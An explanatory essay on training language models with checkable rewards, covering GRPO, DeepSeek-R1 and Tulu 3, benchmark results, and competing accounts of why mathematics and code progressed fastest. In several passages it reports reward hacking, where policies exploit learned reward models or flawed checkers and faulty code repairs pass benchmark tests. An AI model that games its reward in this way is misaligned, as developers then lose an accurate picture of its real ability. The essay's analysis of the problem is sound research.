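# Checkable rewards in AI training: a property of the domain or a choice by developers?

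## What is a checkable reward, and what is in dispute?

Large language models are programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train them to predict the next token in very large text collections, a stage called pretraining, and then adjust them for particular uses. One way to adjust them is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and the training program changes the model's numerical weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward is checkable when a program can work it out without asking a person. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, and in coding, it runs the model's code against a set of tests.

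Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, and they call the program or model that does the scoring a verifier or checker. Since late 2024 the method has become central to training leading models, which have made their most striking gains in that time in mathematics and code. One explanation is that answers in these fields are inherently easy to check, and another is that developers just built checkers for them first. Which explanation is right affects what gains to expect in medicine, law or office work, where answer keys are scarcer.

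### One training step

The training program gives the model, called the policy in this setting, a prompt such as a mathematics problem and has it answer several times. The policy picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI that made the method widely known, used 16 rollouts per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to twice that later in the run.

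The verifier then scores each rollout. DeepSeek's model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could find it and compare it with the answer key. For competition programming, the verifier ran the code against prewritten test cases. A second, smaller check tested whether the reasoning was between the right tags. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so a muddled argument that ended in the right number received the same reward as a clear one.

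Next comes a comparison within the group. DeepSeek used an algorithm named group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which turns each reward into an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ is the average reward of all the rollouts for that question, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts pass and get a reward of 1, and the other 6 fail and get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The formula then gives each passing rollout (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

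In the last part of the step, the training program updates the weights to make the tokens of the two passing rollouts more probable and those of the six failures less probable, in proportion to the advantages. To keep the change small, the algorithm caps the credit for moving a response's probability far from its old value and subtracts a penalty when the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. The updated policy then answers a new batch of questions.

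The formula gives more weight to the rarer outcome. If a share $p$ of the group passes, each pass gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). When 1 of 8 answers passes, its advantage is +2.65. When 7 of 8 pass, each pass gets only +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. If all pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The standard deviation is also zero in that case, so programmers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. One later variant of the algorithm filters them out.

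A reliable checker is therefore not enough by itself. The developer also needs a supply of tasks that the current model sometimes solves and sometimes does not, and has to renew that supply as the model improves. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and the start-ups that supply them. Several said that a task should have a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Even with a true pass rate of 2%, a group of 16 rollouts contains no success about 72% of the time, and a group of 64 about 27%. One interviewee also suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

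Attempts have to be quick and easy to score because training uses so many of them. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million scored attempts. A person who spent one minute scoring each would need about 89,000 hours. Over that run, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition exam for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

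### Where the method came from

GRPO and the checkable reward have separate origins. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024 to save memory. The standard algorithm of the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt, because each attempt is compared only with others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question. Its rewards came from a learned scoring model, not directly from an answer key.

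Training with checkable rewards drew public attention when OpenAI announced its o1 model in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024. OpenAI reported that accuracy kept rising as it used more computation for reinforcement learning, and that o1 averaged 74% on the AIME, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say in the announcement what the reward was, but Barber and Denain describe o1's training material as mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers.

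Two months later, *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models after pretraining, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its verifier gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and training used PPO. The paper cited earlier work that had trained models on their own correct solutions or on the results of running code, and one project that had used the same kind of reward for mathematics alone. It did not claim to have invented the practice.

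Of the 29,946 prompts in that first training set, 7,473 came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and 7,500 came from MATH, a harder collection. The other half were ordinary instructions with added constraints that a program could test, and the team had a small checking function for each type of constraint. The set contained no code. So the first work to use the name RLVR already went beyond mathematics and code, the two fields now associated with it, and it did so because someone wrote checkers for the constraints.

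In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based rewards on a large model. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models now follow that pattern.

Before RLVR, the usual reward for a language model came from human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people would favour, then train the policy to score well on those predictions. The method works for nearly any kind of text, but the reward model only approximates what people want. A policy strongly optimised against it can find responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking.

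DeepSeek kept learned reward models away from its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. It had no rule for scoring general conversation, so it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, using another language model in place of human judges. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. *Tulu 3* similarly reports, on a smaller scale, that adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable reward gave worse results than using the verifiable reward alone. Rule-based verifiers also make errors, and a policy can learn to exploit some of them, but persuasive wording cannot make a wrong number match an answer key.

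### How fast, and where

The steepest recorded rise in scores is on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote and vetted. Each problem would typically take a specialist hours, sometimes days, and a program scores the answers. When the test launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, reported 19% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 97.6% for that model. henry reported that by 22 September Astra had also solved the one problem that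 no model had solved before.

The last two percentages come from different versions of the test. On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4 it repaired 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Faulty problems tend to lower scores, since a model that reasons correctly may not match a wrong answer key. In the extreme case that all 19 had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score on the old set would have been 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been about three-fifths of that. Three-fifths is still far below 97.6%, so the corrections account for part of the rise but probably not most of it.

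OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it paid for FrontierMath and has had access to 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. If this access had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch held back, yet Epoch found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. The samples are too small for this gap to mean much, but it does not suggest leakage.

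A full score on Tier 4 still leaves mathematics to be solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and asked for proofs or disproofs that a computer could check. Astra, with a budget of $300 per problem, resolved 3% of them.

The early gains in code were just as abrupt. OpenAI placed GPT-4o in the 11th percentile of human competitors on simulated contests from the programming site Codeforces, and o1 in the 89th. The best-known test of practical programming has been SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must repair a bug in a real software project so that the project's tests pass. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (March 2025), a survey, reports that SWE-RL scored 41.0%, the best result among medium-sized models. SWE-RL's reward was a simple rule that compared the model's repair with the one in the project's history.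 The benchmark has since become a less reliable measure, because wrong repairs can pass many of its tests.

In more recent figures, mathematics and code look less like a single category. Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, with separate versions for the two fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also shows uneven gains. Among coding tests, the score on DeepSWE rose from 72.7% to 74.1%, while the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 37.3% to 57.9%. Scores barely moved on some biology and health measures (59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, 60.5% to 63.4% on HealthBench Professional), but more than doubled on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists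 under professional work, from 18.1% to 41.4%.

Percentages on different tests are not on a common scale, and a gain of three points on one may be harder to achieve than a gain of twenty on another, so comparing them supports only fairly modest conclusions. Models have improved most in mathematics, and a lot but less consistently in code. They have improved little in several other fields, but in a few they have begun to improve quickly.

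### The rival explanations

The intrinsic account holds that the subject matter determines whether a reward is checkable. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* argues that mathematics has followed precise rules of logic for millennia and its answers are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes. A problem whose answer is a single number can be graded without a laboratory, a simulated office or an expert. Barber and Denain, whose interviews mostly concern money and logistics, also say that mathematics tasks are relatively easy to produce, because most need only a question and a verifiable answer, not an environment for the model to act in. An essay or a treatment plan has no such answer to check against, and on this view no amount of spending will produce one of the same quality.

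The investment account explains the differences between fields by what developers chose to pay for. Mathematics and code came first and still have the most training material. Other fields, on this view, have lagged because nobody had built the tasks and graders for them. The spending is now large. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed putting more than $1 billion into training environments over the following year. Much of the new demand is for office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, carried out in imitation versions of commercial software. Filing expense reports becomes verifiable when an engineer builds the copy and writes the grader, though few people would have described it as naturally verifiable, the way they describe algebra.

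A third possibility, between these two, is that developers found many of their checkers ready-made. Schools and competitions had been producing problems with answer keys for generations, and programmers had been writing tests for their own software, all for reasons unrelated to training language models. If so, the head start came from the institutions that left such records, and building a checker looks easy in mathematics mainly because other people had already done the work.

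The fourth candidate is the abundance of mathematics and code in pretraining text, which has an effect without any checker. *DeepSeekMath* trained a small model further on 150 billion tokens of mathematical text, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 2.9% to 20.5% before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may then be drawing out an ability that models gain from this text but don't gain in fields with less data.

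All four fit the history so far, so we can't choose between them from the history alone. They differ on what should happen when a field that has lacked a checker gets one.

| Explanation | What should follow when a field receives a new checker |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Fast gains only if the field allows cheap and reliable scoring. Elsewhere the checker will be noisy, and progress will stall or turn into reward hacking, whatever the budget. |
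| Investment | Gains follow the money, including in fields once thought uncheckable. The order in which fields advance tracks their commercial value. |
| Inherited checkers | Quick and cheap gains where an institution has kept a large stock of settled answers. Slow and costly ones where every task has to be written from scratch. |
| Pretraining data | Little gain unless the model already succeeds now and then. Better data should help even without the checker. |

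The pretraining row follows from the GRPO formula. If a model never succeeds at a task, every attempt in a group gets a reward of zero, so training has nothing to reinforce, however good the checker is.

The explanations can also be true together, to different degrees in different fields. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", which combines the two main accounts. Value is a reason to invest. A task may be quantifiable by nature, or only because somebody has already worked out how to score it. This makes office workflows an awkward test case. A rapid rise there would fit the investment account, since the checkers are new and expensive. But a defender of the intrinsic account could reply that a spreadsheet total was always either right or wrong, and that the money went where checking was easy.

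## Are some tasks by nature easier to check than to do?

Solving a hard sudoku can take half an hour of trial and error. Checking a finished one takes a minute, because it only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. The intrinsic account generalises from cases like this. If some tasks are by nature easy to check and others aren't, reinforcement learning should progress fastest on the ones that are, whoever funds it.

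In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned this idea into a prediction. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability, for Wei, consists of five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
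2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

His reason is that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information. One of his examples, a geometry puzzle, has all five properties. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Google's AlphaEvolve, a sophisticated guess-and-check system, has tackled problems of this kind. Everyone agrees that smaller is better, a computer can test an arrangement for overlaps almost instantly, and the side length of the outer hexagon ranks all the valid arrangements. Nobody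 needs to know the best answer in advance, so the puzzle is better evidence for the intrinsic account than a competition problem, which a program can usually grade only because somebody has already solved it.

As further evidence, Wei writes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. But he adds that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens the evidence. If researchers mostly build benchmarks for tasks they can score, most solved benchmarks will test checkable tasks, whether or not being checkable makes a task easier for AI to learn.

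Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, came to a similar view from the history of computing in *Verifiability* (November 2025). He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could specify the job as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. For neural networks, he argues, a better predictor is whether the system can practise the task. Practice needs an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). Karpathy thinks this explains why progress is "jagged", with mathematics and code far ahead of creative and strategic work.

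Karpathy's conditions describe a task's surroundings at least as much as the task itself. A company's customer database is not resettable until an engineer copies it. His examples of verifiable tasks include the amount of time people spend watching videos. Choosing videos for a viewer has no correct answer in the way a sum does, but video platforms record viewing time, and a program can use that record as a reward.

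### The theory behind the asymmetry

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, sorts problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make them easy to check but hard to solve, although nobody has proved it.

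Sudoku on larger grids is a standard example of a task that is easier to check than to do. Checking a completed N × N grid takes about 3N² look-ups, because each cell belongs to one row, one column and one box. That is 243 look-ups for the ordinary grid and 1,875 for a 25 × 25 one. But every known method of solving the puzzle takes exponentially longer on the worst cases as the grid grows. Wei gives adding two 900-digit numbers as an example of a task without this asymmetry. Adding them takes about 900 column additions, and so does checking the answer, because the obvious way to check it is to repeat the addition.

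Mathematical reasoning, like sudoku, can be easier to check than to do. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes an argument as a chain of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion. The writer has to find the whole chain, while a checker only has to test each link. If ten moves look plausible at each of ten steps, there are ten billion possible chains, but a checker given one of them has only ten links to test.

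An easy check also lets developers use a model's rare successes. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and a perfect verifier identifies any success. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts as about $1 - e^{-pk}$. If $p$ is 1%, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including a success. Without a verifier, the developer has 300 answers, of which perhaps three are right, and cannot identify the right ones.

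*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examined why an easy check should help a model learn, starting from a puzzle about training on human preferences. A developer can fit the policy directly to the preference data, or train a reward model first and use it to train the policy. Adding a reward model cannot add information about what people prefer, and may lose some. The paper proved that under idealised assumptions both routes lead to equally good policies. Yet in its experiments on summarising text, which used the same data, starting model and optimisation method for both routes, the policies trained with a reward model had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by GPT-4o.

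Their explanation is that the verifier is simpler to learn than the policy. In their maze example, a model can recognise a good path by learning only that it reaches the goal without going through a wall, but to produce one it has to learn which way to turn at every square. A model can therefore learn the verifier from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then has fewer policies to search, because it considers only those that are best according to some simple verifier.

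Swamy and colleagues tested this by trying to remove the difference in difficulty. They cut the summaries to two words, so that writing one was about as simple as judging one, and the advantage of the detour fell to at most about one point. In another test, the reward measured how much of a human-written reference summary appeared, in order, in the model's summary. A verifier needs the reference text to compute that reward, and a model that has the text can write it out. The detour brought no improvement in this test. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the five others they considered.

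The experiments support the intrinsic account in that the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on the task. But the task was summarising, which people judge by preference, without an answer key. If a good summary is also easier to recognise than to write, then being easier to check than to do cannot be what sets mathematics and code apart. The difference would then most likely be a check accurate enough to resist reward hacking over millions of attempts.

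### When checking is the harder part

The appeal to NP is partly circular. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is little evidence of how many of the tasks people care about are easy to check. Some tasks are easier to do than to check. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that only prints "hello", but no program can decide for every program whether it will stop. Similarly, a computer can quickly multiply two enormous prime numbers, but nobody knows a fast general method for confirming that an enormous number is the product of exactly two primes.

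One reply is that whoever sets the task can refuse answers that are hard to check. If an employer asks for a program that stops and receives one she cannot follow, she can ask for a plainer one or for a proof that it stops. NP is already defined in a similar way, since the solver can supply supporting evidence with the answer. On this view, the examples above are unfair to the checker, who has to judge the result without seeing the working behind it. Finding a security hole in a large program can take weeks, but once somebody has pointed it out, another engineer can usually confirm it quickly.

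That reply is persuasive about showing that a fault exists, but much less so about showing that there are none, because the checker then has to rule out every possible fault, while someone who wants to hide one needs only one place to put it. Reinforcement learning can also produce hidden faults through reward hacking, without anyone intending it. A developer can guard against this by rejecting every answer that the verifier cannot confirm, but some good answers will then go unrewarded.

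Essays have the same problem. Wei points out that checking all the statements in an essay might take longer than writing it. One wrong date shows that an essay contains an error, but approving the essay means checking every claim. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is about training with checks of this type, which can reliably reject some bad answers but cannot reliably certify good ones. Its examples include the public unit tests that come with coding tasks, since a program can pass them and still fail on other inputs. The problem therefore also affects coding, one of the two fields that supposedly have natural checkers.

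Wei gives a diet of only bison and broccoli as an example of an idea that takes a few seconds to state but would take years to test on a general population. A better grading program would hardly shorten the trial, because people's bodies have to respond to the diet before there is anything to grade.

### Measuring the gap in language models

These examples compare tasks in the abstract. For training, it also matters whether a particular model is better at checking than at doing, and researchers have measured this directly. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap as

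$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f \text{ after filtering by } g) - J(f)$$

where $J(f)$ is the average score of model $f$'s answers, and the other term is the average score of those that remain after model $g$ has checked them and thrown some out. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and the checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it keeps 36 right and 18 wrong, so two-thirds of the remaining answers are right and the gap is about 27 percentage points. A checker that accepted right and wrong answers equally often would have a gap of zero, however many it accepted.

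Song and colleagues had each model produce 128 answers per question and check them itself. On grade-school and competition mathematics, medium-sized and large models generally showed a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The smallest models showed almost none, though they solved some of the problems. On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point for every model tested, including one that answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model has either learned a fact or hasn't, so checking adds little.

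Song and colleagues got a surprising result with 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, which a person can check in seconds. Qwen-2 72B, which has 72 billion adjustable weights, solved 8.8% of them, and keeping only the answers it judged correct raised the figure to 25.8%. The 7-billion version solved 2.1% and gained nothing from checking, and in the other model families only the largest models showed a real gain from checking. So sudoku, the textbook example of a task that is easier to check than to do, was no easier to check for most of the models. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of mathematical checking in their pretraining text but little sudoku checking, though they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

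This matters little for sudoku, since a few lines of code can check a grid perfectly and no developer would use a language model for it. In fields where a model is the only practical checker, it matters more, because how much easier checking is than doing depends on what the model has learned as well as on the task.

Later studies found that mathematics has an advantage even when models do the checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that filtering answers by a model's verdicts consistently helped more on mathematical and logical tasks than on others. They conclude that some tasks are inherently easier to verify. That is plausible, but if Song and colleagues are right about pretraining, the same pattern could arise because models have read more worked mathematics. Comparing tasks cannot separate the two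 causes.

Lu and colleagues also found that models, especially those with reasoning training, gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker of a different family. This may be because models with reasoning training already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1 or 2% from two older families.

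The checker's advantage also shrinks as the policy improves. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models as both solvers and checkers, and found that the mistakes of strong solvers were harder to detect than those of weak ones. Checkers also tended to be better at judging problems they could solve themselves, although this relation was weak on the easiest problems and inconsistent on the hardest. A developer who relies on a model rather than an answer key may therefore have to keep improving the checker as the policy improves.

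For very difficult mathematics problems, the evidence that checking is easier than solving is weaker than it looks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three leading models write solutions to open-ended problems of this kind and then judge their own solutions step by step. The share of steps a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. But a model that approved every step without reading it would get the same score for judging as for writing, since it would be right about every correct step and wrong about every incorrect one. The result therefore shows only that the models rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

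Whether checking is easier than doing depends on a model's exposure to the material, and this is clearest for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and trained models from four families on paraphrases of them. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the models could state the facts and judge whether a proposed answer was right. All the models learned to judge answers before they learned to state the facts. In most cases the gap closed once the models had seen the facts often enough, and it reopened when training moved on to unrelated material, because the ability to state the facts faded faster than the ability to recognise them.

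Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but when asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. For winning lottery numbers, which few people write about, the gap between answering and checking did not fully close for any year. The question format explains part of the difference, since random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores. It cannot explain why the gap widened and narrowed with exposure.

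This seems to conflict with the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues found on trivia, but the two studies measured different things. Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers, and a model that has learned a falsehood will probably both state it and approve it. Davidson and colleagues gave models right and wrong answers from other sources. A model can be good at recognising mistakes about a basketball game in supplied answers and still be poor at catching its own.

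### What prior work can buy

The examples that best support the intrinsic account, such as sudoku and packing hexagons, need no answer key. But much of the mathematics in RLVR is hard to check without one. If a model answers 204 to a competition problem, often the only way to check is to solve the problem again, as with the 900-digit sum. Equations are an exception, because anyone can substitute the answer back in. For the rest, checking is trivial only when somebody has already worked out the answer.

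Wei himself says that such preparation, which he calls "front-loading", can improve the asymmetry of a task. His main examples are answer keys and thorough test cases. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the same idea in its evaluation. The models under test have to solve each problem from scratch, while the models that grade them have the reference answer, a full solution or both, so they don't need to be as capable.

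Mathematics is well suited to this because an answer key, once made, stays correct and serves for every attempt. Suppose an expert spends an hour on the key to a problem and training uses the problem for 640 attempts. The key then takes less than six seconds of the expert's time per attempt. Fact-checking 640 essays at an hour each takes 640 hours, because each essay makes different claims and checking one helps little with the next. Some tasks fall in between. Wei notes that for the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would help, but a checker would still have to look up many correct answers.

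Developers can also buy more checking capacity. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), the graphics processors that ran the model sat nearly idle while ordinary processors checked the proofs, and the remedy was to run many more checkers in parallel. Developers can also correct for some of a verifier's errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), Cai, Wang and colleagues estimated how often a verifier rejected right answers, adjusted the training to allow for it, and obtained better results.

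Disagreement about what counts as good is harder to remove. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* proves that when people disagree about the right answer, a verifier that always gives the same response the same verdict cannot be perfectly accurate. A developer can avoid this only by changing the task, for example by asking for an essay without factual errors instead of a good essay.

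Developers can often provide Wei's remaining property, continuous reward. He suggests averaging right-or-wrong results over many examples. This works better for ranking models than for ranking several solutions to one problem, but a developer can often rank solutions by giving partial credit, such as the share of tests that a program passes.

| Wei's property | What the task fixes | What prior work can buy |
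|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Mostly fixed. If informed people disagree about what is good, more spending on the checker will not settle it. | A narrower task on which people do agree, at the risk of leaving out what they cared about. |
| Fast to verify | Fixed where the result itself takes time, as with a diet. | A great deal where one answer key or test suite serves for many attempts. Much less where every response needs its own investigation. |
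| Scalable to verify | Fixed only where each check uses up something scarce, such as a patient or an expert's attention. | Almost everything else, through more processors and more copies of the software. |
| Low noise | Partly fixed. Some checks can find faults but never show that there are none. | More tests, corrected answer keys and estimates of the verifier's error rates. |
| Continuous reward | Partly fixed. A packing has a size to measure, while a final answer is right or wrong. | Partial credit, if somebody can divide the task into parts that a program can score. |

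## Where did the answer keys and test suites come from?

Competition organisers wrote answer keys because they had many entries to mark, and programmers wrote tests to check whether a change had broken their software. AI researchers later collected these answer keys and tests and adapted them for their own use. They left out large parts of mathematics in the process, and many of the resulting checks were less reliable than they looked.

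### From competitions to training sets

The Mathematical Association of America sets two AIME exams a year, each with 15 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade the exam by exact match, as *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, points out. The format also means that human markers don't have to read the working. The related AMC exams are multiple choice, which is just as quick to mark.

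Volunteers then put the problems online. *BRIGHT* (2024) describes the wiki of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a website for competition mathematics, as a place where users post contest problems with solutions. *HARP* (2024) took 6,574 problems from it, covering American competitions from 1950 to 2024. Users tend to draw a box around the final answer, so a script could find it. The HARP team discarded any problem whose solutions had different boxed answers.

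The site's discussion forum is larger and messier. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025) started with 1,076,712 discussions and used a language model to pick out the 478,337 that contained a mathematics question. Forum users don't always box their answers. *Omni-MATH* (2024) looked for posts with a boxed answer or a "solution" tag, assuming these were more likely to be right, and had GPT-4 rewrite them to end in a boxed answer.

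MATH, which supplied 7,500 of the prompts for *Tulu 3*, came out of the same competitions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gathered 12,500 problems and wanted to score answers by comparing strings of characters. This only works if the same answer is always written the same way, so they set rules for the answer key. For example, probabilities had to be simplified fractions, and polynomials had to run from the highest power to the lowest. The comparison program also ignored spaces and treated 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Hendrycks and colleagues saw it as an advantage that grading didn't require theorem-proving software.

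For pretraining, they also collected over 100,000 exercises from Khan Academy, an online school, and generated about 5 million more with 100 scripts in the mathematics program Mathematica. A script that generates an equation can also solve it, so an answer key for routine calculation takes almost no work to produce and doesn't have to come from existing material.

These keys brought no rapid progress for several years. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH, while a computer science student who disliked mathematics scored about 40%. They estimated from the trend that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to match that student. The answer key was public more than three years before OpenAI announced o1, so something else had to change first. Better pretraining may have been that change, because reinforcement learning cannot start until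 a model sometimes succeeds.

### Fitting the problems to the checker

When developers began to train on these problems, many were multiple choice, a format that suits exams but makes a poor reward. With five options, a model that guesses at random is right one time in five. At least one guess in a group of 16 will be right about 97% of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. *Big-Math* (2025) found more than 117,000 multiple-choice questions among its sources and removed them for this reason. Many came from good competitions, so the team had language models rewrite 47,000 questions without the options.

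Answers that are formulas cause a different problem, because a program may fail to recognise that two expressions are the same formula. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe, borrowed the AIME's solution and made every answer a whole number. When the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model changed the question to ask for a + b + c. The resulting set has about 17,000 problems. *SBSC* (2025) did the same for test problems. In one, about drawing balls from an urn, the original answer was the probability 1/5, and the new version asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, 6.

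A little information disappears in this step. The numbers (1 + √5)/2 and 2 + √5 both turn into 8, so a model could find the wrong one and still get the reward. Such coincidences are probably rare. The loss of proofs matters much more. One question in the forum collection asks for all natural numbers x and y such that

$$2^{2^x} + 1 = 17y$$

Trying x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 3, 5, 17 and 257. Only 17 is a multiple of 17, which suggests that the answer is x = 2 and y = 1. This is correct, but the hard part is showing that no larger x works. (From x = 3 onwards, the left-hand side always leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 17.) An olympiad marker would give little credit for the guess alone, but an answer checker gives it the full reward.

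*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that MathArena, an evaluation platform, dropped some competition problems because they asked for a proof or a construction. It converted others into questions with a final answer when this didn't make them much easier. Languages such as Lean let a computer check proofs directly, but someone first has to write the problem in that language.

Competition problems also leave out two other parts of mathematical work. They are already stated in mathematical terms, so the solver never has to decide which features of a bridge or an epidemic to put into the equations. The solver also doesn't choose the problem, and knows that it has an answer, whereas a research mathematician may spend a year discovering that a question was the wrong one to ask. The checkable mathematics used in AI training is therefore only part of the subject, and competition organisers did much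 of the selecting long before anyone trained a model on it.

### From software projects to tasks

Programmers check their work with unit tests, small programs that run one part of the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Many projects run all their tests automatically on every proposed change, a practice called continuous integration. A long-lived project builds up a large stock of these tests. Programming contests similarly use a "judge" program to test each entry on inputs the contestant can't see. The 2023 survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* lists programming courses and online judges such as LeetCode among the sources of early tests for code-writing models.

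Those exercises were short. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drew much larger tasks from the records that software projects keep on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A project's users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A contributor with a fix submits it as a pull request, and the maintainers merge it if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues turned these records into tasks in four steps.

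1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in the language Python. Popular projects tend to have better tests.
2. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files, a sign that the contributor had written a test for the fix.
3. They rewound the project to its state before the fix, added only the contributor's new tests and ran them. Then they added the fix and ran the tests again. A task survived only if at least one test changed from fail to pass and the software installed and ran without errors.
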